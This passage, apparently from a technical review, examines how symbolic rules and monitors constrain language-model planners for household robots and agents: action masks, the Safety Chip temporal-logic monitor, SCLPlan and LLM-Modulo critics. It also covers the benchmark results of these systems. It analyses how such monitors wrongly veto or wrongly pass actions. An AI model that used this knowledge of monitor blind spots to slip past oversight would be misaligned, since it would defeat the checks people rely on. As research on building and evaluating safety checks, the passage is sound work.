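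The mask allows a token only if adding it to the words so far produces the beginning of a possible action's text. After "open", for example, the model can name only closed containers near the robot. The program sets the probability of disallowed tokens to zero and rescales the rest. This makes the mask a hard veto, whereas Grounded Decoding gives hazardous words only a small penalty.

The same mask limits the search. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible plans and returns more often to branches that look promising. At each point it follows the allowed token with the highest value of

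Q + U

where Q is the branch's estimated value from earlier visits. U is proportional to the language model's probability for the token after masking, and it shrinks as the search visits the branch more often. A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets a negative score that depends on its length and its estimated distance from the goal. Standard planning heuristics supply that estimate, so the agent needs no learned value function.

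The rules therefore determine which plans the search can consider, and the language model influences which of them it tries early. The model's preference has less influence as the number of visits grows, and the search stops at the first permitted plan it finds that satisfies the formal goal.

That goal comes from the benchmark's symbolic description of the task, which a fixed program converts into PDDL. A robot in a real home would have to infer the goal from what the user said. If it got the goal wrong, the mask and the search would still produce a valid plan, but for the wrong task.

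### Rules without search, and search without rules

Albinhassan and colleagues tested the agent on 200 VirtualHome tasks and 134 ALFWorld tasks, using Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The "direct" model in this table chose one action at a time from camera images. The other versions planned from the facts that the agent had gathered by exploring. The success rates were:

| Version | VirtualHome, 4B | 9B | 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | 9B | 27B |
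|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.5% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.9% |
| No mask or search | 66.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 15.4% |
| Mask only | 84.0% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| Mask and search | 94.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 95.5% |

The mask-only version follows the language model's preference among the actions the rules allow. In VirtualHome, this is nearly always enough for the two larger models. In ALFWorld, less than a third of its plans reach the goal, although the rules permit every step. A rule can stop the robot from putting a plate in a closed fridge, but it can't determine whether the plate belongs there. Albinhassan and colleagues point out that ALFWorld also requires longer plans, with successful ones taking up to 30 actions, compared with eight in VirtualHome.

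The ALFWorld percentages for the partial versions fit totals of 125 or 130 tasks, not 134, so the comparison may leave out a few tasks where exploration failed. This would change the figures by only a point or two.

The direct models had neither the action rules nor the formal goal test. The 63-point lead of the 4B agent over the direct 27B model in ALFWorld therefore measures how much hand-written knowledge of the simulator helps. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced, did much better as a direct model, scoring 91.0% in VirtualHome and 50.8% in ALFWorld.

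### When the planner has the wrong facts

Before planning, a vision-language model explores the room and proposes facts from the camera images. A program accepts an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. A plan is guaranteed to be executable in the simulator only if these facts and the action rules are correct.

Exploration caused most of the agent's failures. The agent missed an object or recorded a wrong fact in about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Another 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had gathered usable facts. A typical problem was a small, low-contrast object, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop.

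If the agent doesn't notice the fork, no action involving it meets its preconditions. The mask then removes "grab fork" even if the fork is right in front of the robot, which is a false veto. A wrong location can cause the mask to both remove possible actions and allow impossible ones. Suppose the fork is in an open drawer beside the robot, but the planner's facts place it in a closed drawer across the room. The mask forbids grabbing the fork from the open drawer, and later allows the robot to grab it from the other drawer, where there is no fork.

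The agent can't recover from this during execution, because it carries out the whole plan without looking again and receives error messages only during exploration. Reporting the error, as CAPE does, might help, but it doesn't guarantee recovery. The direct 27B model received error messages but completed only 25.7% of the ALFWorld tasks in which one of its actions had failed.

A false veto can take a masked system far from the user's request. In the coffee example, suppose the coffee is now within easy reach, but the vision model misses the cup. The mask removes the coffee option, and a mask-only robot again brings water, even though it could have brought coffee. The robot still follows the language model's preference among the permitted actions, but those actions together had only 2% of the model's probability before masking.

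Rescaling hides this warning sign. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the probability that remains before rescaling the *feasible mass*, and measures the distortion at each step as its negative logarithm. With natural logarithms, the distortion is about 3.9 when 2% remains and 0.02 when 98% remains. A designer could have the robot look again or ask the user when the feasible mass is very low. The robot would ask some unnecessary questions, because sometimes the cause will be harmless, such as the model assigning more probability to a different format.

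The search in Albinhassan and colleagues' agent offers some protection, since a plan to fetch water doesn't satisfy a goal that names coffee. But if the search finds no plan that reaches the goal within its time limit, it returns the permitted plan with the highest value.

### Constraints that the language model writes

People wrote the action rules for the household agent, but in *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes constraints from the user's description of what they want. In the main test, a player of the board game Risk explains a strategy and the system places the player's troops. The model turns the explanation into pairs, each with an intent, such as reinforcing a border, and a constraint, such as placing five troops on a particular territory.

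The model then proposes candidate actions, and a program discards those that break the current constraint before they enter the search tree. The language model's probabilities help guide the search through the remaining actions. A hand-written formula scores the resulting positions in Risk, while a language model does the scoring in the arithmetic and computer-aided design tests. Alrashedy and colleagues describe these judgments as soft scores among candidates that are already feasible. But in the arithmetic and design tests, language models also help check the constraints, so the veto there is less independent of the proposer than the word "symbolic" suggests.

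If every candidate action breaks the constraint, the published algorithm falls back on those that pass another test, which the paper doesn't define. This keeps the search from running out of actions but may allow one that the constraint forbids. A last check removes unsupported actions from the finished plan without replacing them, so the user may receive only part of a plan.

The constraint normally overrides the model's choice of move when the two disagree. But the language model also wrote the constraint, so if it misread the strategy, its later and possibly better judgments cannot correct the mistake. Compared with the players' own placements, about one in five of the extracted territories was wrong (precision 0.82), and the constraints missed about one in five of the territories that players had chosen (recall 0.81).

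Alrashedy and colleagues measured how far the system's troop placements were from the players' own, with lower scores being better. With GPT-4.1, their method scored 0.51, ordinary tree search 0.76, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning 0.54. Their ablation gives little support to their claim that the gains come mainly from restricting the possible actions. On 200 examples, removing the constraints raised the score only from 0.51 to 0.52, removing the intents raised it to 0.53, and removing both raised it to 0.79. Using either the constraints or the intents alone seems to provide nearly all the benefit.

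They also claim that the method is robust to moderate errors in the constraints. To test this, they took 100 Risk examples and had a language model put wrong troop numbers into 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the constraints. The placements got gradually worse as the share of wrong constraints rose.

This test covers only mild errors, because it changes how many troops go to a territory, not which territory they go to. The system can still reinforce the right territory with the wrong number of troops. But a constraint that names the wrong territory can exclude the right one, as happened in some of the failures Alrashedy and colleagues describe. In one case, a player saw the yellow continent as a base for reaching all the others and spread 14 troops over five territories on four continents. The system put all 14 on one yellow territory.

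### How masking word by word changes preferences

A mask can distort the language model's preferences even when every rule and every fact is correct. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a command can begin with word X or word Y:

| First word | Probability | Chance of an allowed ending | Product | Share among allowed commands | Share with word-by-word masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
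| Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

Conditioning on allowed commands removes the forbidden whole commands and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This gives Y 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%. A word-by-word mask allows both X and Y, because each has at least one allowed ending, so X keeps its 90%. After X, the mask removes 99% of the probability and rescales the remaining 1% to 100%.

Let X be "bring" and Y be "ask". After "bring", the language model gives "coffee" a 99% probability, but the mask correctly removes it because the coffee is out of reach, leaving only "water". After "ask", the model always continues with "the user". It assigns asking the user about 11 times the probability it assigns bringing water, yet the masked robot brings water nine times out of ten. If the program always takes the most probable word, the robot brings water every time.

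A mask on whole actions doesn't have this problem. SayCan scores each label on its list as a whole, so it would compare 0.009 with 0.1 and ask the user. But scoring every action is impractical in a domain as large as VirtualHome.

To generate allowed commands one word at a time in the same proportions the language model gives them, a program has to multiply each word's probability by the chance that the model would then finish with an allowed command. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the same condition for exact conditioning. A mask treats that chance as 1 whenever it is above zero. A program therefore needs a soft score at every word to enforce a hard veto on whole commands without distorting the model's preferences.

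Albinhassan and colleagues use a word-by-word mask, so their mask-only version can make this mistake. They don't measure how much it contributes to the low success rate in ALFWorld. The full agent is probably much less vulnerable, because its search can go back and try the other word.

The problem also affects software agents that write tool calls in a fixed format. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that companies widely use constrained decoding, including in OpenAI's interface. As far as they know, all the systems they discuss mask one token at a time.

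### Correcting the distortion

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem by asking the Mixtral language model for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without a mask, its answer ended in 1 about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar (a formal definition of the allowed strings) that permitted only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Only 30% of the masked strings ended in 1, because the model began with 0 about half the time and then had to finish with 00000.

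Their remedy, ASAp, generates many outputs and uses each one to adjust the next. After it produces 00000, it records how much probability the mask removed at each step and lowers its estimate of the chance that a string beginning with 0 will be valid. The next attempt is therefore less likely to begin with 0. With enough samples, the outputs follow the language model's relative probabilities for the allowed strings, but on some problems 2,000 samples brought little improvement.

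Following the language model's probabilities more closely doesn't always produce better answers, because it helps only if the model already tended towards the right one. On one set of programming problems, samples from ASAp, which does this, were correct 38% more often than those from plain masking. On another set, they were correct 73% less often, counting only problems that both methods could solve.

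Several later methods are meant to reach the same target faster. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique that repeatedly revises an output until its distribution approaches the desired one. *AdapTrack* (2025) backtracks during generation, depending on how much probability the constraint has ruled out. In the example, removing 99% of the probability after "bring" would be a good reason to reconsider that word.

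Dang and colleagues use a simpler model, trained to imitate the language model, to estimate the chance that a partial output will reach an allowed ending. They keep several partial outputs at once and favour those with a higher chance. An ordinary mask can also let a model keep opening brackets until it runs out of space to close them, so their mask removes any token that would make it impossible to finish the output within the length limit.

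Of the corrections made during generation, the one in *The Parser Already Knows* by Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) needs the least computation. They generate 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar and train a small model to predict which partial outputs will lead to valid complete ones. The program multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction. Forbidden tokens stay at zero, so the hard veto still holds.

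On 12 of 14 grammars for a programming task, the logistic-regression version came at least as close to the language model's own preferences as plain masking did. It took an average of 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking was best on one. Özgü and colleagues used Mistral 7B, an old and small model, and measured closeness to its preferences but did not test whether the outputs were correct.

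*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to suit the grammar. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved results by an average of 9.8 points over masking that always takes the most probable allowed token, with no extra computation during generation. Like retraining a robot model on the movements its checker rated higher, it reduces disagreement by changing the model that proposes actions. None of these methods can recover an action that the rules wrongly forbid. If the vision model has overlooked the coffee, a perfect correction could lead the robot to ask the user, but the robot still couldn't choose the coffee.

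## Safety Chip: a temporal-logic monitor that stops the robot

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that enforces rules about the order of events, such as "do not enter the kitchen before washing". A precondition mask does not enforce such rules by itself. The monitor tracks what the robot has done and vetoes any proposed action that would break a rule.

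### From a sentence to an automaton

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the kind of temporal logic that Safety Chip uses. In LTL, the kitchen rule is:

¬kitchen W wash

Here "kitchen" is true when the robot is in the kitchen, "wash" is true when it washes, and ¬ means "not". W stands for "weak until", which means the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or forever if that never happens. A robot that never washes and never enters the kitchen therefore obeys the rule. The stronger operator U ("until") also requires the right side to happen eventually, so it would make the robot wash even if it never needed to enter the kitchen.

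A program turns the formula into a small state machine, or *automaton*, which has three states for this rule. In "waiting", the robot has neither washed nor entered the kitchen. In "free", it has washed and may go anywhere. In "broken", it entered the kitchen before washing, and it can never leave this state. "Waiting" and "free" are *accepting* states, in which the robot may end its task.

| Sequence | Proposed action | Automaton before | Automaton after | Result |
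|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Walk to bathroom | Waiting | Waiting | Allowed |
| First | Wash | Waiting | Free | Allowed |
| First | Walk to kitchen | Free | Free | Allowed |
| Second | Walk to hallway | Waiting | Waiting | Allowed |
| Second | Walk to kitchen | Waiting | Would be broken | Refused |

Safety Chip allows an action if the automaton can still reach an accepting state afterwards, and allows the robot to finish only if the automaton is in an accepting state. Under the rule "if you open the fridge, close it later", the robot may open the fridge because it can still close it, but it may not finish with the door open.

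The full procedure has five steps:

1. A person writes each constraint in English.
2. A language model picks out the words for objects and places, and a program matches them to a list of known objects by similarity in meaning. The language model translates the rest of the sentence into LTL, with letters in place of the objects, and the program puts the object names back.
3. An expert in LTL checks the formula.
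4. A program joins all the formulas with "and" and builds one automaton from the result.
5. The monitor works out how each proposed action would change the relevant facts, follows the automaton, and allows or refuses the action.

Joining the formulas lets the monitor detect conflicts between rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to visit the television after it puts a book on the shelf, and another forbids it from going near the television. Two separate monitors would both let the robot shelve the book, but it could then neither visit the television nor finish. The joint automaton has no path to an accepting state once the book is on the shelf, so the monitor blocks the robot from shelving it.

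### Why a score for a single action is not enough

Walking to the kitchen obeys the rule in the first sequence and breaks it in the second. A score that depends only on the action is the same both times, so any threshold allows both attempts or refuses both. Including the robot's current state in the score helps only if that state records the washing, and a camera may show the same hallway and empty gripper before and after the washing.

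In SayCan, the language model's score depends on the history because the prompt lists the earlier steps. But the score is soft, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot follows the rule.

The automaton provides the missing memory with one of three labels, however long the robot has been running. A soft score can use this memory too. For example, the controller in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) ranks candidate movements by their predicted progress from the automaton's current state. So a designer who needs rules that depend on the robot's history can use either a score or a veto.

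### Prune, stop or explain

The simplest way to handle a blocked action is to remove it from the options and have the language model choose again. Yang and colleagues point out that this gives the model no new information, so it will probably choose something similar. If the monitor blocks "walk to kitchen", the model might propose walking to the fridge, which is in the kitchen.

The monitor can also stop the robot. This works with any controller, including one that cannot process an explanation, but the task goes unfinished unless a person steps in. Stopping can also be unsafe. If a rule requires the robot to switch off a stove after switching it on, stopping while the stove is on breaks the rule.

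Like CAPE, Safety Chip re-prompts with an explanation of the refusal. The automaton detects the violation, and a language model only puts the reason into words. In one example, the robot has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The monitor refuses a move to the bathroom and then a move to the living room. The language model then plans a route through all three rooms in the right order.

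Re-prompting can also enlarge the task. In a published run with ten constraints, a user asks the robot to deliver a book to the bookshelf. The worked example in the prompt takes five actions, but the robot takes 17. After it shelves the book, the monitor blocks it from finishing because shelving the book requires it to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. The robot does both and tries to finish again, but the monitor blocks it because it still has to visit a statue. The first explanation omitted the statue, but the automaton still enforced that requirement, so the omission only added a round of re-prompting.

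The action "walk to bedside table" took the robot through the hallway, which triggered a rule requiring it to visit the statue, even though the action's name doesn't mention the hallway. *GARV* (2026) describes a verifier for this problem that checks every route a planned action might take. It returns either a certificate, which is valid relative to its model, or a route that breaks a rule. If the robot can be made to follow a particular route, the verifier also looks for the most efficient safe one.

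In effect, a robot with Safety Chip pursues the user's request within the rules and treats every "later" rule as an additional goal. The language model cannot change the rules, but it still makes every choice they leave open.

### When no permitted action leads to the goal

Suppose the user wants coffee from the kitchen, but the robot must wash before entering and the only sink is in the kitchen. This is a *deadlock*, meaning that the robot can still move, but no permitted action leads to the goal.

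The automaton doesn't reveal the problem. It is in an accepting state because the robot obeys the rule by staying out of the kitchen, and it doesn't encode where the sink is. The robot may wander through the other rooms if the monitor only prunes actions, and the language model may keep proposing the same two steps if it is re-prompted. Stopping is the best response here, provided that the robot tells the user which rule prevents it from completing the task.

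A deadlock can also appear halfway through a task. The monitor lets the robot open the fridge because the automaton has a path back to an accepting state, but the robot can't follow that path if the door then jams. To rule out such cases, the monitor would need to search ahead using a model of what the robot can physically do.

Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the constraints contradicted the task. Safety Chip aborted each time without entering an unsafe state, while the two comparison agents attempted the task and violated the constraints. Yang and colleagues don't specify what triggers the abort, such as a maximum number of refusals.

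### Results in simulation and on a robot

Yang and colleagues used 20 household tasks in VirtualHome, each with one to five constraints. The constraints in one set of tests concerned only visits to four rooms, while those in the other also covered actions such as opening and grabbing objects. Every agent used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long outdated.

A run succeeded if it was executable and ended in the goal state, and it was safe if it never broke a constraint.

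| Agent | Rooms, success | Rooms, safety | Objects, success | Objects, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Constraints in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Constraints in the prompt, worded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

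The 100% safety rates nearly follow from the design, because the monitor's automaton also defined what counted as a violation, and the monitor read the true state from the simulator. The 98% success rates are more informative, because vetoes could easily have made the tasks impossible. But the researchers had made sure that every task was achievable under its constraints, and each prompt included a worked example with the right actions for the task.

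The agent with constraints in its prompt received no error messages about them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the veto from the effect of the explanations. Yang and colleagues didn't test pruning alone.

They also tested two tasks on a Spot robot among 23 objects and landmarks, with up to ten constraints per task, and ran each task twice. If they tried every number of constraints from one to ten, that makes 40 runs per agent. They assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. Safety Chip succeeded in 98% of runs and was safe in every run. The language model with the constraints in its prompt also succeeded in 98% of runs, but was safe in only 34%. Code as Policies, a method in which the language model writes a complete program in advance, succeeded in 53% of runs and was safe in 55%.

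The gap grew much wider with more constraints. With fewer than five, the agent with the constraints in its prompt was safe in 75% of runs and Code as Policies in 70%. With more than five, these rates fell to 0% and 40%. Newer language models would probably obey more of the constraints unaided, though these tests can't show how many.

### A guarantee about the formula

Safety Chip guarantees that the robot obeys the formula, as long as the monitor receives correct facts and correctly predicts what each action will do. Yang and colleagues state this assumption. Under the rule "never pick up phone", if the vision system mistakes the phone for a remote control, the robot can pick it up, which is a false pass. If the system mistakes the book for the phone, the monitor blocks every attempt to pick up the book, which is a false veto.

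A mistranslated rule has the same two effects. The worked examples that Yang and colleagues gave their translator include one that is backwards. The sentence is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", and the formula is:

¬grabbed(A) W at(B)

This means the robot must not pick up A until it is at B. If A is a towel and B is the kitchen, the monitor lets the robot enter the kitchen without the towel and stops it from picking up the towel before it gets there. The next example in the prompt rephrases the same idea and has the correct formula.

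In another published example, the rule is not to pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge, but the translated formula refers to the salmon and the freezer. If the user meant the fridge, the robot still can't pick up the pie after putting the fish there. Because the formula uses U instead of W, the robot also can't finish any task until the salmon is in the freezer, although the user only stated a prohibition.

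Without the expert check, translation errors lowered the safety rate by 16 percentage points in the room tests and 6 in the object tests. They lowered the success rate more, by 22 and 10 points, because some of the wrong formulas forbade steps that the task needed.

Safety Chip also can't enforce rules that nobody wrote down. *Graphormer-Guided Task Planning* (2025) criticizes LTL methods, including Safety Chip, for requiring people to list every safety condition in advance.

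### How often translations are wrong

Safety Chip's translator follows the design of an earlier system, Lang2LTL. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that Lang2LTL translated only 2.1% of nested technical requirements correctly because it was built for simple navigation commands. GPT-4o reached 14.7% with five examples, and its errors were mostly names that didn't match the objects and events in the context.

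English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, traced errors to the same step. The best system translated the logic perfectly in three simulated settings when the sentences had placeholders for the objects and actions. When it also had to work out which object a phrase such as "the glass for alcoholic beverage" referred to, its accuracy fell to between 46% and 60%. Even these figures may be too high, because they nearly match the results of a test that checks only whether a formula accepts one good sequence and rejects one bad one, which a wrong formula can pass.

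Current models do much better. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. They ran the two large models once per test and compared them with a small translator that fits on a robot:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
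|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Unfamiliar nested formulas | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Mine rover commands | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

These rates apply to single instructions, and a robot may need many rules. If each of ten rules has a 91% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 39% of the time. If each has a 97.2% chance, all ten are right 75% of the time.

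Some errors also recur across models. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that models often reversed the "if-then" of one requirement, an error similar to the reversed rule about the towel.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a translator that uses conformal prediction to detect when it is unsure and ask the user for help. With a target of 99% correct translations, it reached 99.24% and needed help in 4% of cases. The test cases resembled the examples used for calibration, as the method requires.

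Safety Chip instead relies on an expert to check the formulas. Yang and colleagues argue that checking a formula is easier than writing one, citing *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022). That study found the most errors when people translated English into LTL, but it also found errors when they read formulas, including among researchers who had used LTL before. The study began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL at a colloquium and the audience missed it.

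Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of rules in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average and tended to approve the rules. An expert checking Safety Chip's formulas would probably do better, because comparing one formula with one sentence is easier than judging a whole set of rules. Still, a tendency to approve is a serious weakness in someone whose job is to catch bad formulas.

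### Symbolic oversight that repairs a step

Formal rules can also be used to make a refused action possible. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, describe SCLPlan, which combines a language model with a conventional planner that uses PDDL rules:

1. The language model translates the request into a formal goal.
2. The planner searches for a complete plan that reaches the goal. If it finds one, the robot carries it out.
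3. If there is no such plan, or if a step fails, the language model proposes the next action.
4. The planner treats the preconditions of that action as a goal of its own. If they already hold, the robot performs the action. If not, the planner looks for steps that make them true, and the robot takes those first.

The cycle then starts again. If the language model proposes putting an apple in a container and the robot isn't holding the apple, the planner adds steps to walk to the apple and pick it up. CAPE would instead send back an error message and leave the repair to the language model.

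When the planner finds a complete plan, it determines every action, and the language model influences those actions only through the goal it wrote, even if that goal is wrong.

Byrd and colleagues tested SCLPlan on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, on 16 harder simulated tasks such as "cook an egg", and on ten tasks with a Spot robot. The success rates were:

| Version | ALFWorld, GPT-4o-mini | ALFWorld, GPT-4o | Harder tasks, GPT-4o-mini | Harder tasks, GPT-4o | Robot, GPT-4o |
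|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 35.1% | 61.9% | 6.2% | 31.2% | 50% |
| With repair of preconditions | 81.3% | 97.0% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 70% |
| Full SCLPlan | 99.3% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Planner only | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 30% |

The 99% in the paper's abstract is the ALFWorld result with GPT-4o-mini (133 of 134 tasks). With GPT-4o, repairing preconditions accounts for nearly all the gain, and searching for complete plans adds only two tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the scores for the language model alone are out of date.

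The robot results are much weaker evidence. The paper gives one outcome per task for each version, so 100%, 50% and 30% mean ten, five and three successes in ten attempts. Ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Some results on single tasks are also hard to explain by the design. The version that only repaired preconditions failed three tasks that the language model alone had completed.

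A repeated test in ALFWorld gives better evidence of reliability. Byrd and colleagues ran ten tasks ten times each with GPT-4o. SCLPlan succeeded in all 100 runs, compared with 60% for the language model alone.

On the harder tasks, the planner almost never found a complete plan, because no available action is called "cook". The language model chose about 64% of the actions there, compared with about 20% in ALFWorld. The language model's share of the decisions therefore depends on how much of the task the written rules cover.

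Like a precondition mask, SCLPlan doesn't enforce the kitchen rule by itself. If the language model proposes picking up the coffee, the planner may send the robot into the kitchen before it has washed. A monitor like Safety Chip could prevent this, but it would have to check the steps the planner adds as well as those the language model proposes.

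## LLM-Modulo: proposing again until every critic accepts

Safety Chip checks each action just before the robot takes it, whereas the LLM-Modulo framework checks a complete plan before any action is taken. A language model writes the plan, and a group of programs called *critics* tests it. If a critic rejects the plan, the framework sends the objection back to the model, which tries again. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed the framework in *Position* and argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves.

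Newer models have made the claim about planning out of date. But each new attempt is another chance for the critics to accept a bad plan, and a better language model makes this less likely without ruling it out.

### The loop and its critics

1. The language model reads the task and writes a plan.
2. If a critic needs a formal notation, a language model translates the plan into it.
3. Each critic tests the plan.
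4. If the critics accept the plan, the program returns it.
5. If not, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt, and the loop starts again until it reaches a set number of rounds.

As in CAPE, the new prompt can include the reason for the refusal. It may contain only a request for another attempt, or it may name one error, list every error or suggest a repair.

*Hard critics* test correctness, such as whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the timings fit. VAL, a standard program for validating PDDL plans, is a typical hard critic. *Style critics* test things like the user's preferences, and they may be language models. Kambhampati and colleagues count a plan as valid once all the hard critics accept it, so a style critic can prompt a revision, but a plan can be valid without its approval.

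Every hard critic can veto a plan, however confident the language model is in it. But the language model determines which plans the critics see and in what order. The system in effect chooses the first plan that passes every hard critic, even if a better one exists.

If the coffee is out of reach, the critics reject a plan to pick it up from where the robot stands. If the formal goal specifies coffee, they also reject a plan to bring water. If no later proposal passes, the loop ends without a plan, and the program can report this to the user.

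Requiring many critics to agree also increases false vetoes. If each of ten critics wrongly refuses 5% of good plans, independently of the others, only about 60% of good plans pass all ten. Often this just adds a few more rounds. But if a critic always refuses a certain kind of good plan, more rounds won't get that kind of plan accepted.

### Why language models may judge only style

Kambhampati and colleagues based this restriction partly on 2023 experiments with GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 had to colour a graph so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticize and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes failed to recognize a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

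*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters. When asked whether a candidate answer to a planning question was valid, the models were right 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the models held some information about validity that they didn't use in their answers. The largest commercial models may be much better judges, but higher accuracy alone wouldn't make them sound, because they could still accept an invalid answer.

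### Sound relative to a model

A critic is *sound* if it never accepts a plan that violates the requirement it checks. In LLM-Modulo, every hard critic is sound, and the program returns a plan only if all of them accept it. Every plan it returns therefore meets all the requirements, however poor the language model is, though a poor model may never produce an acceptable plan.

The logic is valid, but "correct" here means correct according to the critic's own description of the world. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that a plan accepted by VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model". For the guarantee to hold in a real kitchen, several other things must be true:

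- **The action rules match the robot.** Like any precondition test, VAL accepts impossible plans if the rules overstate what the robot can do.
- **The starting facts are right.** A plan to take milk from the fridge is valid on paper even if someone has finished the milk.
- **The requirements cover what matters.** If no rule mentions spills, a plan that tips a full cup can pass.
- **The translation preserves the plan.** If the language model changes "the cup on the counter" to "the cup on the table", VAL checks one plan and the robot carries out another.

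A language model may also help write the critics. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that it draft the action rules or the checking code and that experts correct the draft. They object to using language models to judge correctness, but if an expert misses a mistake in the draft, the language model has still partly decided what counts as correct, and the mistake affects every plan in every round.

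Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo draft critics for travel plans in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. The drafts needed only small repairs, such as corrected function calls, to work as well as the existing critics. This is encouraging, although the researchers could compare each draft with a working critic, which a designer in a new domain doesn't have.

### Blocks, parcels and holidays

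The first results used language models that are long outdated. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, success reached 82% in *Blocks World*, a standard test about rearranging stacks of blocks, and 70% in Logistics, a test about delivering packages. On a version of Blocks World with disguised names, success reached only about 10%. VAL works equally well whatever the names are, so the proposer was at fault, and even a perfect critic can't help if the language model never writes a correct plan.

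The travel study used 180 requests for trips, each with a budget and sometimes other conditions, and allowed ten rounds. The share of fully acceptable plans rose from 4.4% to 20.6% with GPT-4-Turbo, and from 0% to 5% with the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Using GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gundawar and colleagues also tested each group of critics separately:

| Critics in the loop | Plans meeting all hard constraints | Plans meeting all commonsense constraints | Plans meeting everything |
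|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Format only | 3.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Hard only | 5.6% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Commonsense only | 5.0% | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| All | 6.7% | 13.3% | 5.0% |

With hard critics alone, about ten of the 180 plans met every hard constraint, but only about three of those were acceptable trips. The other seven broke a commonsense rule that the hard critics don't check. With all the critics, about nine plans were acceptable. These numbers are small, but they illustrate how much a guarantee depends on which requirements have a critic.

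Only some of the commonsense constraints concern style, though Gundawar and colleagues treat them all that way. The rule that a trip should include a variety of restaurants is a matter of style. Other constraints test whether the itinerary is complete or its details are valid, such as whether a restaurant is in the data. All of these critics were ordinary code, so the study doesn't test a language model as a judge.

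The study also reports that the system delivered a plan for 97.8% to 100% of requests, although the critics can have accepted only a small share of these plans. The program apparently submitted its last plan for scoring when the rounds ran out. That is reasonable in an experiment, but in actual use the guarantee holds only if the program withholds plans the critics reject.

### Scheduling with ten rounds

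Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the travel test with other models and added three scheduling tasks. The first figure in each cell is the success rate with a single prompt, and the second is the rate with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo:

| Model | Travel | Route through several cities | Meeting friends | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
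| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% → 15.0% | 6.2% → 12.1% | 32.8% → 51.9% | 36.9% → 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 56.1% → 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% | 57.1% → 69.5% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop raised every success rate in the table, but its effect on the hardest problems depended on the task. On routes through ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved only from 8 to 15 correct answers out of 200, and GPT-4o from 0 to 6. On the hardest meeting problems, with ten friends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 11 to 32 out of 100, and on the hardest calendar problems GPT-4o improved from 50 to 75 out of 100.

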